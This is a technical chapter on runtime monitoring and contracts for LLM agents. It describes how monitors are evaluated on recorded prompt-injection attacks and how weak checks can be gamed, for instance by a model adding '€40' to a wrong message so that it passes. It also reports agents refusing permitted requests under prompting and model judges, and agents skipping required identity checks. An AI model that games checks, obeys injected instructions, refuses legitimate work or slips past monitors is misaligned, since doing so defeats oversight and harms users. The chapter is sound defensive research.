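A tool can also enforce types either while the model writes or afterward. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, contrasts restricting the model to valid output with letting it write freely and repairing the result, as BAML does. The restriction guarantees correct syntax but can make the model's reasoning worse. Neither method ensures that €40 is the right amount.

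Some of the few measurements of retrying with an error message come from DSPy, a framework for building programs out of model calls. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of retrying on 500 questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. On a task of writing quizzes in a standard data format, the share in the correct format rose from 37.6% to 98.8%, and the share of valid quizzes rose from 30.5% to 70.5%.

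The gains were much smaller when the rules were less closely related to the goal. For questions that needed several searches, the rules required each search query to be short and different from the previous ones. The share of these rules that were met rose from 66.2% to 88.0%, but correct answers rose only from 41.6% to 43.0%, or seven more questions out of 500. In a tweet-writing task, retrying made the model much better at avoiding hashtags, but the share of tweets faithful to their sources fell from 79.0% to 70.4%.

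DSPy has since replaced these assertions. One replacement, BestOfN, makes up to N attempts and returns the first output that scores above a threshold. If none does, it returns the highest-scoring one, according to DSPy's *Output Refinement*. A program that treats every returned output as a pass would then accept one that failed.

### Retrying against a weak check

Retrying gives the model more chances to be right, but it also gives a weak check more chances to accept something wrong. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, t the probability that the check accepts a right output, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = pt. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = pt + (1 − p)f. If the program makes up to N independent attempts and stops at the first accepted one, then

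Pr[some output is accepted] = 1 − (1 − s)^N,

Pr[a right output is accepted] = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar (2026) derives the second formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. As N grows, the first probability approaches 1, but the second can't exceed a/s, the share of accepted outputs that are right. More attempts don't increase that share.

Suppose 70% of the support agent's messages to customers are accurate. A second model checks each message, accepting 95% of the accurate ones and 40% of the inaccurate ones.

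| Attempts allowed | No message sent | Accurate message sent | Inaccurate message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 66.5% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 80.8% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 83.9% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 84.7% | 15.3% |

With three attempts, the agent nearly always sends a message, and it sends a greater number of accurate messages than before. But about 15% of the messages it sends are inaccurate, however many attempts it gets. Only a better check or a better agent would lower that share. If the check accepted 10% of inaccurate messages instead of 40%, the share would fall to about 4%.

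The table assumes every conversation is equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent is always accurate in 70% of conversations and always inaccurate in the other 30%, and the check makes errors at the same rates as before. The results after one attempt are the same. A second attempt adds accurate messages in 3.3% of conversations and inaccurate ones in 7.2%, so more than two-thirds of the messages that pass on the second attempt are inaccurate. After three attempts, a quarter of all messages sent are inaccurate.

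Real tasks probably lie between these extremes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that, on mathematical problems, a passing answer was more likely to be a false positive the more attempts the model had needed. An output that passes after several failures is therefore more suspect than one that passes on the first attempt.

An error message can improve the model's odds of correcting its output by identifying what to fix, as in the €400 example. If the specification is weak, the error message could also help the model pass the check without solving the problem. For example, if the check only requires the model's message to state the refund amount, the model can add "€40" to a message that is wrong about everything else.

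Model-based checks can be weaker than the one in the example. Iyengar analysed eight language models' verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Adding judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On difficult science questions, their errors overlapped less, and a majority vote of nine calls produced 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points more correct answers than a single call.

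A strict check can also reduce the number of tasks an agent solves, especially without retries. Iyengar found that when a coding agent had only one attempt at each task, filtering its work through a model-based check lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected correct work.

The number of attempts to allow also depends on how much harm a wrong output does. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave models repeated attempts at programming exercises and counted a penalty for each faulty program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free. For weak models, it could be zero if the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the benefit of a correct one.

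For the refund limit, f is zero because one line of code rejects every amount above €40. The shop can let the agent retry that check several times without risking an excessive refund. Another model has to judge the accuracy of the message, so it would be safer to pass the case to a person after one or two failures there.

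## Rules about the order of actions for a customer-service agent

A check on one model call can stop a refund above the limit, but it can't verify that approval came first, because that depends on what the agent did earlier in the session. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives another example, in which an agent answers the same question about some code twice. The answers are identical, and only the traces show that the agent searched and read the files in one run but looked nothing up in the other.

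Xiao and colleagues' supervision system, ContrAgent, checks contracts on traces. For each action, a program evaluates a few simple predicates, and an automaton uses the results to decide whether the agent has kept the contract. The check uses no language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. The same monitor can block actions during a session or grade a recorded one.

### From English to an automaton

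Under the policy in Xiao and colleagues' main example, the agent must obtain approval, must not refund anything before then, and must never refund more than $42.

A developer first picks predicates from ContrAgent's fixed vocabulary. Some test a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent is calling a given tool or whether a tool's result matches a pattern. Others compare a number with a constant, such as the amount in a call or the number of calls so far. This policy needs three predicates: "approve" (the agent calls the approval tool), "refund" (the agent calls the refund tool) and "amount ≤ 42". The guarantee is then

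(¬refund U approve) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

The guarantee requires that the agent issue no refund before approval, that approval eventually arrive, and that every refund be within the limit. The assumption is "true", so the guarantee applies to every session.

The formula belongs to LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for traces that end. The operators are the same, but "eventually" means before the session ends, and "next" is false at the last action because nothing follows it. A standard construction turns any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads events. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the same construction to monitor conversations for jailbreaks that develop over several turns.

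The refund formula needs three states.

| Current state | Next action | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting (the start) | Approval | Approved |
| Waiting | Refund of any amount | Violated |
| Waiting | Anything else | Waiting |
| Approved | Refund above $42 | Violated |
| Approved | Anything else | Approved |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

A finished session satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in the "approved" state. ContrAgent compares amounts and updates counts before the automaton reads each event, so the automaton receives only true or false values and stays small however large the amounts are.

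### A $50 refund under a $42 limit

In the example, the agent proposes a $50 refund after approval. The table also includes an order lookup before the approval and a corrected refund at the end.

| Action | approve | refund | amount ≤ 42 | State | Verdict on the guarantee | Contract value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | False | False | No amount | Waiting | Currently violated | ACTIVE |
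| Get approval | True | False | No amount | Approved | Currently satisfied | ACTIVE |
| Propose a $50 refund | False | True | False | Violated | Permanently violated | FAIL |
| Propose a $42 refund | False | True | True | Approved | Currently satisfied | ACTIVE |

The monitor rejects the $50 proposal before the payment tool runs, so no money moves. It then removes the rejected call from the trace, which returns the automaton to "approved", and sends the agent a message that names the contract and explains the problem. A contract can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or pass it to a person.

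This formula is still a weak specification. It checks each refund separately, so two refunds of $42 on the same order would pass. Adding G(number of refunds ≤ 1), or a counter for the running total, would fix that. The predicate "approve" is also true as soon as the agent calls the approval tool, even if the request is denied. A better predicate would check the tool's result for an approval.

Predicates about results must also account for failed lookups. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) recommends recording separately whether a lookup returned a value, found nothing, failed, or returned stale data. Otherwise a monitor could fail open, for example by treating a fraud service's timeout as "no warning".

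### Four verdicts and three contract values

The three-valued monitors described earlier return "inconclusive" whenever the rest of the session could still change the answer. ContrAgent splits this verdict in two, depending on whether the trace would satisfy the formula if the session stopped now.

| Verdict | If the session stopped now | If the session continues |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied whatever happens |
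| Currently satisfied | Satisfied | Could become violated |
| Currently violated | Violated | Could become satisfied |
| Permanently violated | Violated | Violated whatever happens |

The refund guarantee can never be permanently satisfied, because the next refund might exceed the limit, but "approval eventually occurs" is permanently satisfied once approval occurs.

The value of a contract combines the verdicts on its assumption and its guarantee:

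- IDLE: the assumption is permanently violated, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- FAIL: the guarantee is permanently violated, and the assumption is not.
- ACTIVE: neither is permanently violated.

ACTIVE doesn't mean that the agent has done everything it should. In the trace above, the contract is ACTIVE before approval has arrived.

FAIL can also be a premature judgment that the agent is at fault. Suppose the contract assumes that the policy service never returns an amount above the order's price. If the agent breaks the guarantee and the service breaks this assumption later in the session, the final value is IDLE. During a session, the monitor blocks violations of both the guarantee and the assumption. It can keep a bad result from reaching the agent, but it can't undo what the tool did to produce it.

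Now suppose the agent must eventually confirm every refund to the customer, or G(refund → F confirm). Like the earlier rule about replies, this is a liveness property. After a refund, the rule is currently violated, but not permanently, because the agent could still send a confirmation. The contract therefore stays ACTIVE. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet duties, and if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation, the contract's value becomes FAIL.

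A developer who wants to enforce the rule earlier can replace "eventually" with "next", as in G(refund → X confirm). The monitor then rejects any other action immediately after a refund, even a harmless one such as looking up the customer's email address. This rule still can't force the agent to act, because the agent may stop after the refund.

Xiao and colleagues prove that for safety properties the live and final verdicts agree if the assumption holds. However, their program can report a violation slightly late. After each event, it rewrites the formula into one for the rest of the session, instead of building the whole automaton, and reports a permanent violation when the new formula simplifies to "false". If the new formula is contradictory but doesn't simplify to "false", the monitor may allow the action that made a violation unavoidable.

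### Finding rules that conflict

Rules that are reasonable separately can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the shop has three:

- The agent must send a confirmation before the session ends.
- It must not send a confirmation before it has called the manager's sign-off tool.
- It must never call the sign-off tool.

An agent can follow any two of these, but not all three. Comparing the rules in pairs would therefore miss the conflict.

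ContrAgent checks whether any trace could satisfy the assumptions and guarantees of all the contracts at once. The check includes basic arithmetic, such as the rule that a count can't be both at most 5 and more than 7. If no trace could satisfy them all, ContrAgent lists every minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of requirements that can't all hold, though the rest could if any one were removed. A core counts as a conflict only if its assumptions can hold together. For example, a contract that assumes the customer is signed in doesn't conflict with one that assumes a guest, because the two never apply at the same time.

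This test misses conflicts that arise only after a trigger. Suppose the agent must send a message to confirm every refund and must also never send messages. A session without refunds satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict, yet the agent can't issue a refund without breaking one of them. A developer could catch such conflicts by rerunning the test for each task the agent should be able to do, adding the requirement that the task occurs (in this case, that the agent issues a refund).

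### Translating the policy

ContrAgent can use a language model to draft formulas from a policy document. The model writes a formula with placeholders, and ordinary code replaces them with predicates from the vocabulary. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues used contracts that people had inspected and left the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

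One of their own examples shows why the review matters. The English rule is that after reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The printed formula is

(¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send,

which doesn't mention reading. An agent that got confirmation, then read a malicious web page, and then sent a message would satisfy this formula and break the rule. A closer translation is

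G(read → ((¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send)),

which starts the requirement again each time the agent reads something untrusted. The shorter version may be only a simplification for the table in which it appears. But only someone who compared it with the English would notice the difference.

### SOPBench: obeying a procedure without refusing everything

SOPBench tests whether agents follow operating procedures in areas such as banking and healthcare. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced an earlier version in *AgentOrca*. In one task, a user may schedule a driving test only if they are at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. Some other procedures accept either of two proofs of identity, and some require checks in a fixed order. The agent reads the rules in English, and a program with the same rules in code checks whether each action was allowed.

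Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of seven areas, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were blocked.

| Setup | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
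| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates ContrAgent's advantage, because the agent in the 32% condition had no instructions about the procedure. It is fairer to compare ContrAgent with an agent whose prompt included those instructions. That agent was nearly as safe, but it refused many requests that it should have carried out. The model judge refused even more. ContrAgent's agent can often recover from a block, because the error message can name the missing step.

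Compared with prompting, ContrAgent did better on longer procedures. With one or two constraints, prompting succeeded more often (87% against 78%). With ten or more, prompting's success rate fell to 18%, while ContrAgent completed every permitted task. On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting's safety fell to 45%. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, but its success rate fell to 68%, because a monitor can stop a bad action but doesn't help the agent find a good one.

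Newer models probably need less help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 39% of Li and colleagues' healthcare tasks with the rules in its prompt, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92%. Both models are now old, and the gap between them suggests that 64% is a poor guide to how well prompting works today.

The same contracts fell short of the live test's 98% when Xiao and colleagues replayed them over recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The contracts caught 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs overall, but only 55% of 95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. They raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover. The live and recorded figures may differ partly because the benchmark normally includes the rules in the prompt, so the recorded agents may already have avoided the most obvious violations.

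SOPBench also makes translation unusually easy because it supplies each procedure as a structured set of constraints and thresholds, whereas the shop would have to start from a policy written in prose.

### τ²-bench: a striking result that rests on one rule

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the shop's situation. This benchmark gives an agent a written policy and has it help simulated customers of a retailer, an airline and a phone company. Its main score depends on the outcome, such as whether the right reservation is cancelled, so an agent can get full marks while breaking rules about how to do the work.

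Xiao and colleagues turned 37 of the policies' rules into contracts and checked 4,464 recorded runs of four models from the first half of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. A task counted as reliably completed only if the agent reached the right outcome in all four attempts without violating a contract. By that standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed no tasks in any of the three areas.

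Almost all of the violations come from one rule, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. The last column of the table below excludes this rule.

| Area | Right outcome four times | And no violation | And no violation of the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
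| Phone company | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

In retail, the rules other than the same-turn rule make almost no difference. Without the same-turn rule, Claude goes from last to first there, since no other model reached the right outcome four times on more than 53% of tasks. In the other two areas, the remaining rules still remove about a quarter of Claude's reliable successes.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used language models to extract the rules and judge the traces, and found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. But the same-turn rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations counted in 140 Claude runs. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times, and o4-mini never did.

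How much the rule matters depends on the message. "I'll cancel that now" does little harm alongside a cancellation call. "Your refund has gone through" is a problem if the agent writes it before the payment tool returns a result, because the payment may fail. A contract that bans both messages treats them as equally serious. Sharma and colleagues ask how developers should separate rules that an agent must obey from advice, and they warn that many minor alerts could hide serious ones.

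Some of the other violations were more worrying. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without the required identity check. In 46% of its successes in Xiao and colleagues' phone-company runs, o4-mini took an action before looking up the customer's data usage. These violations depend on the order of the agent's actions, which the final database may not show. The contracts leave out every rule that needs facts from the company's database, so a run that violates no contract may still have broken the policy.

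### R-Judge: what the trace doesn't settle

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) collects 569 short records of agents at work, which people labelled safe or unsafe. A detector must read each finished record and give the same label. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts from the benchmark's list of risk types and applied them to a version with 571 records, 301 of them unsafe. The contracts caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of their alarms were correct, so they missed about 39 unsafe records and raised about 8 false alarms.

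The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is the usual way to summarize them. ContrAgent scored 91.8%, compared with about 89% for people and 74% for GPT-4o, the best model in the original 2024 study. GPT-4o is a weak baseline, since a detector that called every record unsafe would score 69%. AgentAuditor, which combines a newer model with a memory of past cases, did better than ContrAgent.

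The benchmark also suits contracts because 414 of the 569 original records involve prompt injection, where a web page or email contains text meant to give the agent new instructions. A contract can check for a recognisable sequence in which the agent reads outside content and then does something with it that the user never requested. The next section describes tests of this kind of rule on recorded attacks.

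According to Xiao and colleagues, the records that the contracts missed were dangerous because of what they meant rather than the order of the calls. In one R-Judge case, a user leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. Every call is valid and no step is out of order. Recognizing this mistake requires an idea of what the user wanted, which none of ContrAgent's predicates can provide.

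### Two other ways to enforce rules

AgentSpec and Agent-C also stop an agent's actions before they take effect, but their rules look different. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and an action (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025). One rule, triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompts the user to approve the payment.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules combine words such as Before, After and Forall with conditions on the data in each call. For example, before the agent reads an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C translates the rules, the trace and the call that the model is writing into first-order logic, and a constraint solver determines whether any continuation of the session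 could still satisfy the rules. If none could, or if the solver gives no answer, Agent-C rejects the call.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can backtrack by discarding the rejected call and having the model write another from that point. Companies such as OpenAI don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. In a test with the small open model Qwen3-8B, backtracking completed 42% of retail tasks, while resending the prompt completed 37% and produced about two-thirds more output.

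| | ContrAgent | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of a rule | Assumption and guarantee in temporal logic | Trigger, condition, action | Ordering rule with conditions on data |
| What decides | Predicates and an automaton | Code that runs at the trigger | A constraint solver |
| After a violation | Block, redirect or escalate | Stop, ask the user, run another action, or have the model reconsider | Have the model write a different call |
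| "Eventually" | Judged at the end of the session | Possible in a rule triggered when the agent finishes | Judged when the agent tries to finish |

AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions that receive the user's request and the history so far. A developer can write almost any check on the past, but has to program the search through the history and can't easily test a set of rules for conflicts. Agent-C is better at linking data across calls, such as the order and its owner, but it has no "next" operator. Neither system separates assumptions about the environment from the agent's duties.

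More expressive rules can still be too permissive. A retail policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". The formula therefore permits more than the policy does, unless the payment tool separately checks that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a simulated robot or drive a car. Without rules, the robot agent carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks that involved breaking or dropping objects. With rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any category, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rules would prevent new ones. A better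 test used rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote after seeing a tenth of the cases. These rules stopped 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. Some of o1's rules were too broad. One banned all pouring to prevent spills, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

Kamath and colleagues compared the two systems directly on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

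| System | Retail: policy followed | Retail: task completed | Airline: policy followed | Airline: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |

Agent-C's perfect scores are expected, since it never runs a call that the solver has rejected. They show only that Agent-C enforces its formulas, which may not capture the policy correctly. Agent-C's developers also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, and someone with more experience of AgentSpec might have written better ones. AgentSpec still completed slightly more of the airline tasks.

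More capable models gained less from Agent-C in ordinary use. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised policy compliance on airline tasks from 70% to 100%, but completed tasks rose only from 42% to 44%. Most of the runs it kept within the rules still didn't solve the customer's problem. The benefit was larger when customers tried to cheat. In 17 retail tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment account, Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in five tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

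Xiao and colleagues didn't compare ContrAgent with either system, so the choice depends mainly on what the rules have to express. ContrAgent's automaton is enough for the shop's refund policy, and it typically checks a call against dozens of contracts in less than a millisecond. If the shop also had to confirm that each order belonged to the signed-in customer, Agent-C's rules would express that more directly.

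## Replaying recorded attacks through a temporal monitor

ContrAgent's refund formula has a single predicate for approval, so approving one order would also permit a refund on another. A developer can't add a predicate for every order, because the orders aren't known in advance. First-order temporal logic avoids the problem by letting a rule refer to "the same order", whichever order that is. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules in this logic on thousands of recorded agent runs, most of them attacks. Instead of running an agent, the researchers fed the records to MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, and counted how often the rules fired.

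### A rule about the same object

MonPoly's language is metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which adds variables for data and limits on elapsed time to LTL. One of the rules is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a)).

The rule requires an approval for object a before the agent does anything destructive to a. Because ONCE refers to the trace so far, unlike F ("eventually"), which refers to what follows, the monitor can decide at every event whether the rule holds and never has to return "inconclusive".

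Suppose an agent gets approval to delete file A but deletes file B first.

| Event | Approved so far | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for A | A | None |
| Delete B | A | B |
| Delete A | A | None |

*The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a program that reads a sequence of timestamped tables of facts, one step at a time. For this rule, the program stores which objects have approval. The developer enters the rule in negated form, destructive(a) AND NOT ONCE approved(a), and the program lists every object that satisfies this formula. The list is always finite because the agent destroys only a few objects at any one step, even though infinitely many possible objects lack approval.

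A check on single calls can't express this rule. Suppose the agent gets approval for A and deletes B in one session, and gets approval for B and deletes B in another. Both sessions end in the same call, so a check on that call alone gives them the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Recording that "an approval has happened" doesn't help, because that is true in both sessions. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer could write code that stores the approved objects. The advantage of MFOTL is that the rule takes one line, has an exact meaning, and runs on an engine that many applications can share.

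The metric part limits how old an event may be. In one of the study's invented logs, an agent may export data only if it received consent within the past 24 hours. The agent receives consent at hour 0 and exports at hours 12 and 48. MonPoly accepts the first export and rejects the second. The agent receives consent again at hour 50, and MonPoly accepts its export at hour 60.

### From tool calls to events

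Most of the recorded runs come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure prompt injection. The agent does a job for a user, such as paying a bill, and the attacker's instructions are in the data the agent reads. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in four areas, which combine into 629 test cases. Ordinary code checks the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

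The second source, STAC, contains 483 attack chains in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five rules of the same form, which require approval before an agent destroys something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out, or changes a device or setting. A program sorts tool calls into these classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name. It treats a call to a tool with "confirm" or "approve" in its name as an approval.

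In STAC chain 395, the agent calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The first two match no class, so the program drops them. MonPoly receives approval(395) followed by destructive(395), and the rule doesn't fire. Chain 0 produces a single event, export(0), with no approval before it, so the rule fires.

Every STAC chain is an attack, so the monitor missed chain 395. The program discards the arguments of each call, so the number in brackets identifies the chain, not the object. MonPoly therefore checked a weaker rule than the one above, since any approval in a chain covered every later risky action in it. Like ContrAgent's "approve" predicate, the call to the confirmation tool doesn't show that anyone agreed.

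### Many attacks caught, many false alarms

The rules fired on 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). A bug in MonPoly is unlikely to have affected this count, because Kekatos and colleagues got the same 347 from MonPoly's formally verified version and from DejaVu, an independent monitor that uses a different method. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove that a monitor for this logic is correct.

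AgentDojo also has runs without attacks, so it can show how often the rules raise false alarms. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Area | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

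In banking, an alarm is weak evidence of an attack, because legitimate tasks also move money. Even at the overall rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the five rules to select runs for human review, not to block actions.

The benign rates may be somewhat inflated. The researchers used 123 benign runs and excluded one more because it had no tool calls, but AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks. Adding the 27 attacker goals gives exactly 124, so the benign set probably includes runs in which the user directly asked for an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Such runs would make up 9 of the 25 in banking. If the rules fired on all of those, the banking rate for genuine user tasks would fall from 79% to about two-thirds, which is still far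 too high for automatic blocking.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which Kekatos and colleagues count as early enough to prevent harm. But the rule may have fired on a step in the user's own task. For example, if it fires when the agent pays the user's bill, blocking that payment doesn't stop a later payment to the attacker.

On R-Judge, the collection of labelled agent records from the previous section, the five rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Much of the shortfall must come from the rules being so general, because ContrAgent's contracts caught 87% of the unsafe records without a language model. Those contracts did have the advantage of being based on the benchmark's own list of risks. Kekatos and colleagues go too far in taking the result as a limit on what any monitor can detect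 from the structure of a trace. They reason that many of the records are unsafe because of what the text means.

### Missing approvals and missing clocks

The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so "ONCE approved(a)" is false at every step. The deletion rule then reduces to "never do anything destructive", and the other four rules reduce in the same way, so a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

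Better record-keeping alone wouldn't fix this. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it work alone, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. STAC's users write more often. A strict search of their messages found permission in 39 of the 483 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only three of those.

Approvals are common in traces from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. Its policies require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

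AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge also record the order of events but not their times. Kekatos and colleagues could therefore test time limits only on logs they had written themselves. Those tests show that MonPoly can handle such rules, but not that the rules catch attacks.

They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. The table groups them, with examples for a €40 refund.

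| Fields | Example | A rule that needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14:05 on 3 March | Approval must be less than a day old |
| Actor, tool, action | Support agent, payment tool, refund | Only the support agent may issue refunds |
| Object, recipient | Order 118, the customer's card | The refund goes to the card that paid |
| Source, trust domain | Card number from the order database, an internal system | A card number from an email doesn't count |
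| Approval ID, session ID | Approval 52, session 9 | The approval belongs to this refund |
| State before, state after | €0 refunded, €40 refunded | The total stays within the limit |

A program that runs the agent's tools could record most of this during each call with little overhead. The approval field would still be empty in a benchmark where nobody can give approval.

### Checking where a payee came from

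AgentDojo's traces do contain some useful history. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The calls come in the same order, so a rule has to consider where the number came from, or its provenance. Kekatos and colleagues replaced approval with a test of whether the payee was already known:

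transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p).

A payee counts as known if its account number appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field. A similar rule for the workspace area flags emails to addresses that haven't appeared in a directory field. The table compares each rule with the general one it refines. The rates are lower than the earlier ones because each row uses one rule instead of five.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
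|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace: any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace: email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms and missed only a few more attacks. If the benign banking runs do include nine attacker goals, those could account for all six remaining alarms.

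Because 25 runs are too few to be conclusive, Kekatos and colleagues pooled the benign runs of all the models in AgentDojo's records. The payee rule removed 75 alarms from 700 banking runs, and the address rule removed 37 from 1,376 workspace runs, reductions of about 11 and 3 percentage points. Neither rule added any alarms, which was certain in advance because each rule only adds a condition for raising one. The sizes of the reductions are therefore more informative than the extremely small p-values they report.

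Such a rule is only as reliable as the trace it checks, so the entries that make a payee "known" must come from a source an attacker can't write to.

### ContrAgent's replay and the answer key

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's records, checking runs from 22 models against ContrAgent's contracts. The contracts would have stopped about 71% of the successful attacks, cutting the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The five general rules flagged a similar share for GPT-4o, but with far more false alarms.

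The contracts treat a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's request. They block a call with side effects, such as a payment, if its target is untrusted and isn't on a list of legitimate targets for the task.

Much of the precision probably comes from that list. AgentDojo supplies a reference solution for every user task, giving the sequence of calls that completes it. Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets from the side effects of these solutions and from each area's default data. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The payee's account number appears in the file but not in the request, so it is untrusted, just like an account number planted by an attacker. The monitor can tell the two apart because only the payee's number is on the list.

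The contracts used no information about the attacks, so the test is fair in that respect. But outside a benchmark, nobody has an answer key for each request. The online shop could build part of one from its own records, for example by allowing refunds only to the card that paid for the order. For open-ended requests, it would have to choose between a looser rule and more false alarms.

A second version of the contracts did even better, with an attack success rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%. But Xiao and colleagues extracted these contracts from the recorded attacks, including the attackers' addresses and the injected text, and then scored them on the same attacks. They note that this is an in-sample result. It shows that the contracts can describe recorded attacks, but an attacker with a new address might get past them. A fairer test would extract the contracts from some attacks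 and score them on others.

Of the attacks that the first version missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it give a harmful answer. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

### When a monitor can be exact

Both replays depended on what information the monitor received. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system for connecting different monitors to an agent. A monitor usually receives a reduced version of the trace, with some events and fields missing. The paper states that an exact verdict is possible if and only if any two traces with the same reduced version have the same correct verdict.

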